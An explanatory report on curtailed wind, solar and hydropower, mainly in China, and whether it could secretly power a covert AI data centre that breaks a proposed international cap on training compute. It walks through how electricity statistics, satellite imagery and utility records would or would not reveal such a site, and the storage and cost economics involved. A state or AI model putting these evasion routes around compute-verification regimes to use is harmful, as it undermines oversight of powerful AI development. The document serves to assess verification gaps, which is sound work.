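# Curtailed Wind, Solar and Hydropower as a Hidden Electricity Supply for AI Data Centres

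## What curtailed power is and why it matters for checking limits on AI

Curtailment is output that a wind, solar or hydro plant could have produced but did not, because the grid or the market would not take it. On a windy night, a grid operator may tell a wind farm to run at half the output the wind would allow. The turbines then turn their blades out of the wind and never generate the other half. Global Energy Monitor and the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimate that China's grids turned away 360 terawatt-hours of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, enough to run Mexico for a year (Howe and Varadhan, Reuters, 2026).

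Curtailed power has become relevant to AI because several groups of researchers want governments to agree on limits to the computing used for the most powerful AI systems, and to let one another check that the limits hold. AI computing uses a lot of electricity, so most of the detailed plans for checking include examining electricity use. Curtailed power is a possible gap in those plans, because a data centre running on unrecorded output would use electricity without adding to recorded consumption.

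### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses or produces electricity, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI computing, draws 700 watts, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) compares to the consumption of an average American home. The servers around the chips use more power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW.

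Energy is power multiplied by time. A site that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh), and 1,000 GWh is one terawatt-hour (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW site that runs all year uses 8.76 TWh. The 130 MW cluster would use about 1.1 TWh a year.

Generators seldom run at full power, so the conversion also needs the capacity factor, which is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would make at full power throughout. A 1 GW wind farm whose winds would support a capacity factor of 30% could make about 2.6 TWh a year. If a tenth of that is curtailed, the unused energy comes to 0.26 TWh, which averages 30 MW over the year, or enough for about 23,000 H100s. This average makes the supply look better than it is, because the curtailed energy arrives in bursts with nothing between them.

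### Why grids turn generators down

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second, and storage can absorb only part of any mismatch. When plants offer more than customers want or the lines can carry, some of them have to cut their output. Wind and solar farms are the easy choice because they can do so within minutes and restart just as fast.

Congestion is the most familiar cause of curtailment. The best sites for wind and sun tend to lie far from cities, and developers can build solar farms much faster than grid companies can build the long-distance lines to serve them. Capacity that cannot reach enough customers for this reason is called stranded power. The analysts Howe and Varadhan consulted named the shortage of transmission lines as one of the two main reasons for China's losses.

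Coal was the other reason for curtailment. A coal plant cannot drop below a certain minimum output without shutting down, and restarting it takes hours and costs money. In northern China, many coal plants also heat homes, so they have to run in winter however much wind power is available. China's newly built coal plants also have supply contracts that guarantee them running time. As a result, a nearby solar farm may stand idle at noon while a coal plant burns fuel.

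Low demand can also cause curtailment, even where there are enough transmission lines and no coal plant is displacing renewable power. On a mild, sunny holiday, many offices and factories are shut, few people need heating or cooling, and solar output is high. Wholesale prices can then fall to zero or below, and some plant owners choose to stop generating.

Hydropower is curtailed when a dam spills water that could have generated electricity. Snowmelt and summer rain can bring more water than the turbines can use, or more than is needed to meet demand, and once the reservoir is full the operator has to let the excess past. These surpluses are seasonal, which is why bitcoin miners used to move their machines to the Chinese province of Sichuan for the wet months.

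Anyone planning to rely on curtailed power would want to know whether it will last. Yuan Ren of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie told Reuters that China's curtailment is "structural, not a temporary bottleneck" and expects the pressure to continue through the rest of the decade. But curtailment can shrink. Chile more than doubled its battery capacity in 2025, mostly with batteries at solar plants, which reduced its curtailment.

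### Curtailed energy in the national accounts

Statisticians keep electricity accounts much as a shop keeps stock. What comes in has to equal what goes out, so for any country and any year:

recorded generation + imports = recorded use + losses + exports + net amount put into storage

Curtailed energy is missing from the left side of that line because no generator produced it, and from the right side because nobody used, lost, exported or stored it. Losses here are energy that plants generated but that escaped as heat in wires and transformers.

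An invented country shows what follows. It generates 1,000 TWh and imports 20. Its customers use 930, the wires lose 50, neighbours buy 30 and storage takes a net 10, so each side comes to 1,020. Its wind and solar farms could have made another 60 TWh. Now add a data centre that uses 1 TWh a year, and suppose that any extra grid power comes from plants with fuel to spare:

| The data centre's supply | Recorded generation plus imports (TWh) | Recorded use, losses, exports and storage (TWh) | True curtailment (TWh) |
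|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | 1,020 | 1,020 | 60 |
| Buys from the grid openly | 1,021 | 1,021 | 60 |
| Takes grid power that nobody records as use | 1,021 | 1,020 | 60 |
| Runs on curtailed output over a private line, unrecorded | 1,020 | 1,020 | 59 |

Taking 1 TWh from the grid without recording it would leave a gap of that size in the accounts, most likely visible as an unexplained rise in losses. Direct supply, meaning electricity sent from a plant to a user over a private connection, leaves no gap and changes only the last column.

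Whether a data centre's use of curtailed power disturbs the published electricity balance depends on where the plant's output is metered. If the plant reports what its turbines produce, and the data centre takes its share after that point, recorded generation rises with no matching rise in recorded use. If the plant reports only what it delivers to the public grid, neither figure changes.

China's definitions fit the general picture. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *主要统计指标解释*, the explanatory notes to the country's energy statistics, energy consumption includes wind, solar and hydropower only to the extent that people capture it by technical means and use it as commercial energy. Wind that blows past an idle turbine therefore counts as neither consumption nor loss. The notes cover total energy rather than electricity specifically, but the same principle applies to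 the electricity balance.

Governments publish curtailment separately, and their figures are estimates. A meter can measure what a plant produced but not what it could have produced. The estimate depends on the weather data and on which causes the statistician counts. China's official figure covers only the losses that the authorities attribute to "system reasons" such as congestion. For the first half of 2026, it was 8.6% of solar output and 9.1% of wind. The two research groups that produced the 360 TWh estimate put curtailment at 26.1% for wind and solar together.

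### Proposed limits on AI computing

No government has accepted a cap on AI computing. The proposals come from researchers and campaigners, and they usually set the limit in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans. Four of them name thresholds, with ceilings on a single training run that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

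The strictest is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would require approval and monitoring. No one could keep more than 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, or their equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored building.

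These limits can be converted into amounts of electricity. An H100 performs at most roughly 10^15 operations a second. A site with 10,000 of them, which draws about 10 MW, would reach 10^24 operations in 28 hours at full speed, or in about three and a half days at a more realistic third of that speed. The slower run would use about 830 MWh, which a 1 GW wind farm can generate in under an hour in a strong wind. The loosest limit, 10^27 operations, would occupy 100,000 H100s for most of a year and use about 1 TWh.

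The stricter the treaty, the less electricity a violator would need to break it. Under the strictest draft, a single forbidden run would use too little electricity to show up in any national energy statistic, whatever its power source. Electricity figures could only help to find a site that was large or ran for months. The electricity needed for a given amount of computing is also falling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, which compounds to a factor of ten in five years.

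### Electricity among the signs of a hidden site

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight plans, of which five include monitoring power consumption and none relies on it alone. A verifier, whether an international body, a foreign government or an independent analyst, would also have satellite images, inspections, chip sales records and informants. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) add the paperwork of firms that supply data centres with specialised parts. They point out that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could work even if a state had split its computing among fairly small sites, where satellites work poorly.

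Scher and colleagues argue that electricity supply can help reveal big data centres, which need transmission lines visible even in public satellite images. They add that burying the lines would take a long time and would itself be visible. In their view, inspectors could then visit every site with unusually high electricity demand, including aluminium smelters. Electricity data is also less sensitive than most intelligence, so states could share it more readily.

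Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) go further in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, proposing to estimate a site's computing from its energy use. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and concluded that the growth figures were too high. They expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations, and they list a data centre inside a power plant as one of the method's known weaknesses.

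Such a site weakens both arguments. Every large wind farm, solar base and dam already has heavy power lines to carry electricity out. A data centre beside the plant needs no new ones, so searching for such lines would not reveal it. Comparing recorded energy with declared activity works only if someone has recorded the energy the data centre uses.

Small data centres are also hard to detect, whether or not they use curtailed power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden computing is the weakest point of the verification scheme, weaker than tracking new chips or supervising known sites. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres only above about 10 MW. Joshua Clymer's image classifier caught every one above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A constant 10 MW demand stands out in utility records, but bitcoin mines, smelters, paper mills and large hospitals show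 the same pattern, and the verifier needs the utility's cooperation to see the records. If a state is actively hiding its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a verifier can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

### US–China talks in December 2026

All of this assumes a treaty, and none exists, though pressure for one has grown. In July 2026 the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. By September, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that development needs to slow down. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification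 measures.

The US and Chinese governments have done less. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). As of mid-November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

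The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account had a single line on the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions inspectors or a cap on computing. The next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

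If the two countries agreed on a cap and one of them meant to break it with a covert data centre (one hidden from the other country), there seems to be enough curtailed power to supply it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million AI chips worldwide have no traceable owner. If all of them were H100s in Chinese hands, they would draw about 1.3 GW and use 11 TWh a year, whereas China may have curtailed 360 TWh in six months. It is uncertain whether the surplus comes in the right places and for enough hours to be useful. It is also unclear whether the curtailment figures would reveal the site, because they are estimates and the government under suspicion may be the one publishing them.

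## How much power is curtailed, and where

The main outside estimate of China's unused wind and solar power in the first half of 2026 is about three times the official figures. The National Energy Administration, the energy regulator, reports rates of 8.6% for solar and 9.1% for wind. *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026), a joint report by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) and Global Energy Monitor (GEM), estimates 360 TWh, or 26.1%. It adds the further losses that weather data suggest to the curtailment that China reports.

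### From percentages to gigawatts

Comparing curtailment with a data centre's demand in megawatts requires converting curtailment rates into energy and then into average power. The curtailment rate is curtailed energy divided by the sum of curtailed energy and actual generation, so curtailed energy is actual generation × rate ÷ (1 − rate).

Chinese wind and solar plants generated 1,250 TWh in the half-year, according to TechNode's *China's renewable energy generation surpasses 40% of total power output* (2026). If the solar curtailment rate applied to all of it, curtailment would be 1,250 × 0.086 ÷ 0.914, or 118 TWh. The wind rate would give 125 TWh. The official rates therefore imply about 120 TWh of curtailment, however the output divides between wind and solar.

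The 181 days from January to June contain 4,344 hours, so the averages are:

- official figure: 120 TWh ÷ 4,344 hours ≈ 28 GW
- CREA and GEM estimate: 360 TWh ÷ 4,344 hours ≈ 83 GW

These are the constant loads that would use the same energy over the six months. People's Daily's *上半年全社会用电量同比增长5.3% 三个视角看电力供需新变化* (2026) reports, from the regulator's data, that the whole country used 5,099.9 TWh in that period. That is an average of 1,174 GW. The outside estimate of 360 TWh is about 7% of the national total and more than the 258 TWh by which China's electricity demand grew from a year earlier. The official figure is a little over 2% of the total.

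The surplus is growing quickly by either measure. The official 2024 and 2025 rates below come from Air Freight News' *As China's renewable capacity soars, utilisation lags, data show* (2025).

| First half of | Solar, official | Wind, official | Wind and solar, CREA and GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.9% | 3.0% | – |
| 2025 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 19.7% |
| 2026 | 8.6% | 9.1% | 26.1% |

China's official curtailment rates are now close to a limit that the government has already loosened once. In 2024 it raised the ceiling for energy-rich regions from 5% to 10% of output, according to Bloomberg's *China's Wasting Too Much Renewable Power as Curtailments Rise* (2026).

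### Why 360 TWh is nearer 22% than 26%

The 360 TWh and the 26.1% are inconsistent if the base is China's whole wind and solar fleet. Qin and Shearer report that demand rose by 258 TWh, or 5.3%, which implies total electricity use of about 5,130 TWh. Wind and solar output equalled 24.6% of that, or 1,260 TWh. Applying the same percentage to the official total for electricity use gives 1,255 TWh, and TechNode reports 1,250 TWh. Adding the 360 TWh curtailed brings the fleet's potential output to about 1,610 TWh, so the curtailed share would be 22%, not 26.1%.

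A curtailment rate of 26.1% would require the fleet to have generated only 1,020 TWh of a possible 1,380 TWh. That output is about 230 TWh below the official figure. Qin and Shearer do not discuss the difference, but missing small plants would explain it. They calculated generation from the capacity and running hours that the China Electricity Council, the industry association, reports for each province, and Chinese power statistics often leave out small producers. For example, the monthly output series in China's National Bureau of Statistics' *Energy Production in June 2026* (2026) covers only firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan. Those firms generated 4,750 TWh in the half-year, 350 TWh less than the country used.

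The 2025 figures suggest the same. The 19.7% rate implies wind and solar output about 160 TWh below the official total for that half-year. The shortfall therefore grew by roughly 70 TWh in a year, which would be expected if it were mostly rooftop solar, since that has been expanding fast.

The choice of base could also change the volume. If the 360 TWh covers only larger plants, and small ones lose output at the same 26.1% rate, the true total would be about 440 TWh, or 102 GW. That is probably too high, because a lot of China's rooftop solar is in eastern provinces where estimated losses are small, and much of its output is used in the building underneath. Pairing 360 TWh with the 22% rate is therefore safer.

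Unusual weather adds some uncertainty to the 360 TWh estimate. Qin, Frost and Chien (2026) report in *China Energy and Emissions Trends* that wind speeds in March, April and May 2026 were each lower than in any of the previous ten years. The estimate adjusts for weather, but Qin and Shearer fitted their model to 2020 to 2023, when no spring had such weak winds. If the model overestimates output at very low wind speeds, it will count some output lost to calm weather as curtailment.

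Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026*, found a similar scale for the first quarter alone. He calculated that wind and solar plants could have generated another 170 TWh in those three months, an average of 79 GW, if curtailment rates had not risen over the preceding years. But he is CREA's lead analyst and used nearly the same data and method, so the two results are hardly independent.

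### The northern and western provinces

Most of the surplus is far from China's big cities. Qin and Shearer estimate that in the year to June 2026, curtailment was around 15–30% of wind and solar output in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, all of which send large amounts of electricity to other provinces. In the southern and eastern provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Anhui, the rate was below 3%.

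These regional rates are another reason to doubt the 26.1% figure. A national average cannot be higher than the rate in the worst province, and it should be well below it when several large provinces lose almost nothing. Even 22% looks high when the provinces with the best-known problems lose 15–30%. However, the figures cover different periods, and curtailment rose sharply in 2026, so the first half of that year may have been much worse than the half-year before it.

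Provinces report lower rates. Yu, Norman and Huang (2026), of Global Energy Monitor, give 10–17% for solar in Qinghai, Xinjiang and Gansu in 2025, and 4–9% for wind in six northern and north-western regions. They think the true rates are probably higher. The regulator stopped publishing monthly curtailment by province in March 2026, according to Howe and Varadhan, so outsiders have less data to compare their estimates with.

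The pattern follows where China has been building. The government has steered developers towards "megabases", clusters of wind and solar farms in deserts and other empty land that are meant to send most of their power east. According to Yu and colleagues, nearly 60% of the wind and large-scale solar capacity that started up in 2025 is in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Qinghai, Ningxia and Shaanxi. If Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia were countries, they would rank just behind the United States, Germany and India in operating wind and solar capacity.

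The five exporting provinces accounted for only 46% of the estimated curtailment in June. The rest happened elsewhere, including in Tibet and the north-eastern province of Liaoning. After allowing for weather, Myllyvirta found that output per unit of capacity fell most in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Liaoning, all of which run coal plants through the winter for heat. Bloomberg names Tibet and Gansu as the hubs with the worst curtailment rates in early 2026, but Tibet has far fewer wind and solar plants than Xinjiang, so a high rate there amounts to much less energy.

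Analysts disagree about how long the north-west will have this surplus. Yu and colleagues stress the shortage of long-distance lines. The megabases would need about 27 dedicated lines by 2030 to export the 315 GW of capacity intended for other provinces. Builders finished or started six between 2021 and 2025. The State Grid Corporation of China, which runs most of the country's network, has announced fifteen more for the following five years. Even if it builds them all, the megabases would still be about six lines short.

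Myllyvirta puts more weight on how operators run the system. He blames the guaranteed running time of coal plants and the trade between provinces, most of which is set by annual contracts that cannot adjust to changes in wind output. He cites modelling in which flexible operation would have nearly eliminated the need for curtailment in 2023. If he is right, new rules could remove much of the surplus within a few years, without waiting for new transmission lines. So far, China is moving in the other direction. In the first half of 2026 it added 17 GW of new storage, 26% less than a year earlier, and 30 GW of new coal plants.

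Howe and Varadhan report that solar installations fell 66% in 2026, partly because of curtailment. This slowdown should eventually reduce curtailment, but the fleet is still growing. It reached 1,270 GW of solar and 680 GW of wind by the end of June, according to People's Daily's *截至6月底 全国累计发电装机容量增长10.8%* (2026).

### Spilled water in Sichuan and Yunnan

Hydropower was once the obvious place to look for unused electricity in China. The south-western provinces of Sichuan and Yunnan have the largest group of dams and produce around 43% of the country's hydropower (Li, 2023, *Sichuan, Yunnan Provinces to Improve Electricity Mix*). The clearest evidence on spill comes from *Translation of CSG 2019 Lancang Report* (2020) by China Southern Grid, the state company that runs the network in Yunnan and its neighbours. Yunnan's dams used 99.3% of the energy available to them between January and November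 2019, 6.2 percentage points more than in 2018, which means spill fell from about 7% to under 1%.

Hydropower plants across the company's whole territory generated 378.9 TWh in those eleven months, using 99.6% of the available water energy. They spilled the other 0.4%, about 1.5 TWh. That averages 190 MW, enough to run one large data centre, whereas the wind and solar surplus could run hundreds.

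The improvement was partly luck, because the 2019 wet season brought less water than usual, but demand was also catching up with supply. Aluminium smelters, which use a lot of electricity, had moved to Yunnan for its cheap hydropower, and the province came to produce around 13% of China's aluminium. Then a severe drought emptied the reservoirs, and the authorities told the smelters to cut production by 10%, according to Energy Connects' *Lure of Cheap China Hydropower Backfiring Due to Climate Change*. The drought continued into 2023, when it cut China's hydropower output to about 190 TWh below what normal river flows would have allowed, by Bangkok Post's calculation in *China's hydro generators wait for the rains to come*. By that December, Li was describing two provinces struggling to meet their own demand.

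Dams in Sichuan and Yunnan might now waste roughly 4 to 45 TWh a year through spill, an average of 0.5 to 5 GW. China generated 1,424 TWh of hydropower in 2024, according to REN21's *Hydropower endnotes*. If the two provinces made 43% of it, they produced about 600 TWh. The low estimate applies Yunnan's 2019 spill rate to that output, and the high estimate applies its 2018 rate. Sichuan may spill more or less than Yunnan.

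The surplus could return in a wet year, because dam building has continued. Sichuan's hydropower capacity passed 100 GW in December 2025, about a quarter of the national total, according to Xinhua (2025). The province sends about a third of its electricity elsewhere, so it needs spare transmission capacity when the rivers are high. National hydropower output rose by 49 TWh in the first half of 2026, but in June Myllyvirta warned that the strong El Niño forecast for later in the year might reduce it again.

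Yunnan may also be developing a surplus of solar power. CEEP's *Weekly Energy News* reports that the province led the country in new solar installations in the first quarter of 2026, with 14.1% of the total. Developers chose it partly because dams can hold back water while the sun shines. But when the reservoirs are full, solar farms and dams will compete for the same customers and transmission lines.

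### What a hidden data centre would take

The table below compares the wind and solar surplus with the electricity that data centres of 100 MW, 1 GW and 5 GW would use if they ran continuously through the half-year.

The provincial columns are based on the assumption that the five exporting provinces had 46% of the surplus over the whole half-year, as they did in June, and that each had an equal share. That gives each province 33 TWh (an average of 7.6 GW) under the CREA and GEM estimate, or 11 TWh (2.5 GW) under the official figure. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang probably have more, and Ningxia less.

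| Site | Energy used in six months (TWh) | Share of national surplus, 360 TWh | Share of national surplus, 120 TWh | Share of one province's surplus, 33 TWh | Share of one province's surplus, 11 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 0.43 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 1 GW | 4.3 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 13% | 39% |
| 5 GW | 21.7 | 6% | 18% | 66% | 197% |

A 100 MW site is tiny by any of these measures. A 1 GW site is small nationally but would use a noticeable part of one province's surplus, and a 5 GW site would use most of that surplus or exceed it. The two national estimates differ by 55 GW, which is eleven times the size of the 5 GW site.

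Chips would run out before electricity did. At 130 MW per 100,000 H100s, a 1 GW site would hold about 770,000 of them and a 5 GW site about 3.8 million. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that about a million chips worldwide had no traceable owner. Newer chips draw more power each, so a site would need fewer of them to use the same number of megawatts, but a 5 GW site would still need a very large supply of untracked hardware.

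The provincial totals also overstate the surplus available to a single site, because it is spread among many plants. By Yu and colleagues' count, planned projects in the six northern and north-western regions average nearly 500 MW. Without curtailment, the national capacity factor for the half-year would have been about 19%. At that capacity factor, a 500 MW project could produce 95 MW on average. A 22% curtailment rate would leave 21 MW of that unused, and a 30% rate, the highest in any province, would leave 28 MW.

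So a 100 MW data centre would need all the curtailed output of four or five such projects, and a 1 GW data centre would need that of 35 to 50. Builders of the larger site would have to run private lines from dozens of plants or bring the power in over the public grid, where unrecorded use would appear as unexplained losses. Direct supply from curtailed output alone therefore suits sites of tens of megawatts much better than sites of a gigawatt.

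Large declared data centres already operate in the same provinces. In Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia with a cluster of computing centres, the electricity use of cloud-computing firms rose by 82% in the first half of 2026, according to People's Daily. These declared sites may use some of the surplus power, and an analyst searching there for a covert site would have to tell it apart from many declared ones.

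### Australia, Japan and India

Other countries curtail at rates similar to China's official ones, but their fleets are far smaller. Howe and Varadhan collected the 2026 volumes below, which are converted to average power in the same way.

| Country and period | Curtailed energy (TWh) | Share of output | Average power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's main eastern grid, January–June | 2.93 | 7% of wind and solar | 0.67 |
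| Japan, January–June | 2.35 | 4% of renewables | 0.54 |
| India, April–June | 8.13 | 14% of solar | 3.7 |

A 1 GW data centre running continuously would use 4.3 TWh in six months, more than all the power curtailed in either Australia or Japan. A 100 MW site would use the equivalent of 15% of Australia's curtailed power and 18% of Japan's, much larger shares than in China. Curtailment rose by 37% in Australia and 34% in Japan over a year.

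India curtails more power, but less steadily. In the first three months of 2026, its grids curtailed only 0.47 TWh of wind and solar power, an average of 0.2 GW. Curtailment then jumped in the sunnier April–June quarter, bringing the half-year total to at least 8.6 TWh, an average of 2 GW, or twice what a 1 GW site would need. China's official figure is about fourteen times as large, and the CREA and GEM estimate for China is about forty times as large.

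## Whether a data centre can run on power that comes and goes

A solar farm with a 22% curtailment rate may sell everything it makes until late morning, have most of its output curtailed around noon, and sell everything again by mid-afternoon. AI data centres run best at a constant load. The same yearly amount of curtailed power can therefore run very different numbers of chips, depending on when it is available.

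### When the surplus arrives

Solar surpluses come in the middle of the day, especially in mild, sunny weather. *Green Distributed AI Training* (Tomei, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a typical curtailment event in California lasts 2.5 to 9.5 hours.

Wind surpluses in northern China peak in the heating season, roughly November to March, when the coal plants that heat homes have to keep running. They tend to be largest on cold, windy nights, when factories and shops use little power. A windy spell lasts from a few hours to several days, and a calm one can follow.

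Sichuan and Yunnan have surplus hydropower from about June to October and little or none in the other seven months. River flow changes slowly, so in a wet year a dam can spill water around the clock for weeks.

A site in Inner Mongolia could draw on midday sun and winter wind, but not on summer hydropower, because the rivers are more than a thousand kilometres away.

The most detailed study of these gaps comes from Andrew Chien's group at the University of Chicago, which proposed putting containers of servers at wind farms and running them only on power with no market value. In *Extreme Scaling of Supercomputing with Stranded Power*, Yang and Chien (2016) used 28 months of market records from the American Midwest to measure the duty factor, the share of time a site has power and is running. When they counted only five-minute intervals with negative prices, the best wind site had a duty factor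 of 21%, and 70% of its periods of power lasted less than an hour. When they averaged prices over longer periods and accepted anything below $5 a megawatt-hour, the duty factor rose to 80%.

The 80% figure is of little use to someone trying to keep a data centre's power use out of the electricity accounts. Yang and Chien use "stranded power" for anything the market values at zero or less, including electricity that the grid did take. Of the 7.7 TWh they counted in 2014, wind farms curtailed 2.2 TWh and delivered the other 5.5 TWh at negative prices. A site running 80% of the time would have used a lot of power that would otherwise have been recorded.

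### A 100 MW site on five hours of surplus

A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. If the surplus lasts five hours and there is no storage, the site runs for 5 of 24 hours, a duty factor of 21%.

Running all day takes a much bigger surplus than 100 MW. During the five hours the site uses 500 MWh directly, and for the other 19 hours it needs 1,900 MWh from batteries. If batteries return 88% of the energy put into them, charging takes 1,900 ÷ 0.88, or about 2,160 MWh. The site must then collect 2,660 MWh in five hours, which is 530 MW. For a surplus of *h* hours a day, the general formula is:

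surplus power needed = site's demand × (1 + (24 − *h*) ÷ (0.88 × *h*))

The shortest and longest of the typical Californian events give very different answers for the same site:

| Daily surplus | Duty factor without storage | Storage the batteries must deliver (MWh) | Surplus power needed to run all day (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 10% | 2,150 | 1,080 |
| 5 hours | 21% | 1,900 | 530 |
| 9.5 hours | 40% | 1,450 | 270 |

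The site needs about 2,600 to 2,700 MWh a day however many hours it draws power, but with fewer hours it must draw more at once. Projects in China's north and north-west average nearly 500 MW, so the five-hour site would need slightly more than the full output of one such project every day, or the curtailed output of several.

Batteries of this size are ordinary but expensive. Chinese buyers paid an average of 0.9957 yuan per watt-hour for complete storage projects, including construction, in the first five months of 2026, according to Energy-Storage.news' *China's energy storage market doubles in size for second consecutive year* (2026). At that price, about $148 per kilowatt-hour, 1,900 MWh of storage would cost about $280 million.

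A windless week is much harder to cover. Seven days at 100 MW take 16,800 MWh, which would need a battery nearly nine times the size of the overnight one, at a cost of about $2.5 billion. Recharging it over a month would add 640 MWh a day to the site's normal needs. Yang and Chien found gaps of up to 300 hours in the Midwest, and at today's Chinese prices a 300-hour reserve would cost $44 million for each megawatt of demand. That is more per megawatt than a large data centre campus in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates at $6.4 billion for 170 MW of servers, or $38 million a megawatt.

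Batteries cannot practically carry a data centre through a dry season. A hydropower site with a surplus from June to October would need 509 GWh of storage to cover the other 212 days, more than the 477 GWh in all of China's battery tenders for 2025. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns to carry solar energy between seasons, and estimates that this would save a 1 GW site $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone. However, it requires suitable geology and a chemical plant next to the data centre.

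Even for a site with its own solar farm, the worst stretch of weather matters more than the yearly average. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, modelled off-grid solar and battery systems across the United States, each sized to meet full demand in 99% of hours. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive almost the same sunlight in a year, but power costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and $0.61 at the California site. Most of the difference comes from the gloomiest five-day stretch, which determines how many panels and batteries each site has to buy.

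### Why idle chips cost more than the electricity saved

Arzt and Wolf (2025), in *Navigating the Energy Doldrums*, use a simple measure to decide whether a computing centre should ever switch off to save on power:

cost per hour of computing = (yearly capital cost + yearly energy cost) ÷ hours run

Switching off shrinks the energy cost and the number of hours, but the owner still pays for the hardware. For an AI site, the hardware is nearly everything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the yearly cost of a typical American site at $8.5 million per megawatt of servers. It assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that servers draw 71% of their rated power on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14%. On those figures a megawatt of servers uses about $0.59 million of electricity a year, or 7% of the total. The remaining $7.9 million falls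 due whether the chips run or not. (It includes some staff and maintenance costs, which an idle site might trim slightly.)

A site that draws a steady 100 MW would hold about 124 MW of servers, cost $977 million a year before electricity, and use $73 million of grid power. The results below treat surplus power and private lines as free, and charge 13% of the battery's price each year, the rate Epoch AI uses for buildings:

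| Arrangement | Hours run a year | Yearly cost | Cost per hour of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power all year | 8,760 | $1,050 million | $120,000 |
| Five hours of surplus a day, nothing else | 1,825 | $977 million | $535,000 |
| Five hours of surplus a day and a 1,900 MWh battery | 8,760 | $1,014 million | $116,000 |
| Five hours of surplus a day, grid power for the other 19 | 8,760 | $1,035 million | $118,000 |
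| Wet-season surplus only, 153 days around the clock | 3,672 | $977 million | $266,000 |
| Wet-season surplus, grid power for the rest of the year | 8,760 | $1,020 million | $116,000 |

For each hour of computing, running only in the five-hour surplus saves about $8,000 of electricity but adds about $424,000 of hardware cost, roughly fifty times as much. Free power costs less overall than grid power only if it is available more than 93% of the time. Changing Epoch AI's assumptions moves that threshold only slightly, to 92% if the servers last seven years, 95% if they last three, and 87% if grid electricity costs twice as much.

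Newkirk and colleagues use a rental price of $2.40 an hour for an H100, which consumes about nine cents of electricity in that time. They find that raising an off-grid site's availability from 90% to 99% is worth about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour in computing that would otherwise be lost. A further increase to 99.9% is not worth the cost anywhere in the country.

The battery row is more surprising, because storage is now cheap enough relative to AI servers that a daily surplus plus a battery would cost less than power at the American grid price. But this requires 530 MW of surplus every day. If the surplus came on only 200 days a year, the cost would rise to $211,000 an hour. A battery big enough for a windless week would raise the cost to $148,000 an hour even if the site never stopped, and an owner would do better to shut down for such weeks unless they took up more than a fifth of the year.

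Arzt and Wolf also find that shutdowns save little. At their own university's computing cluster in Darmstadt, fixed costs are about twice the energy bill, so switching off pays only when power costs more than three times its average price. German prices did not average that much in any week of 2024, so week-long shutdowns would not have saved money. With hourly prices, the best policy was to switch off for 0.8% of the time, which saved 0.5%. At Epoch AI's site, fixed costs are more than thirteen times the energy bill, so electricity would have to cost over fourteen times its average price before switching off saved money.

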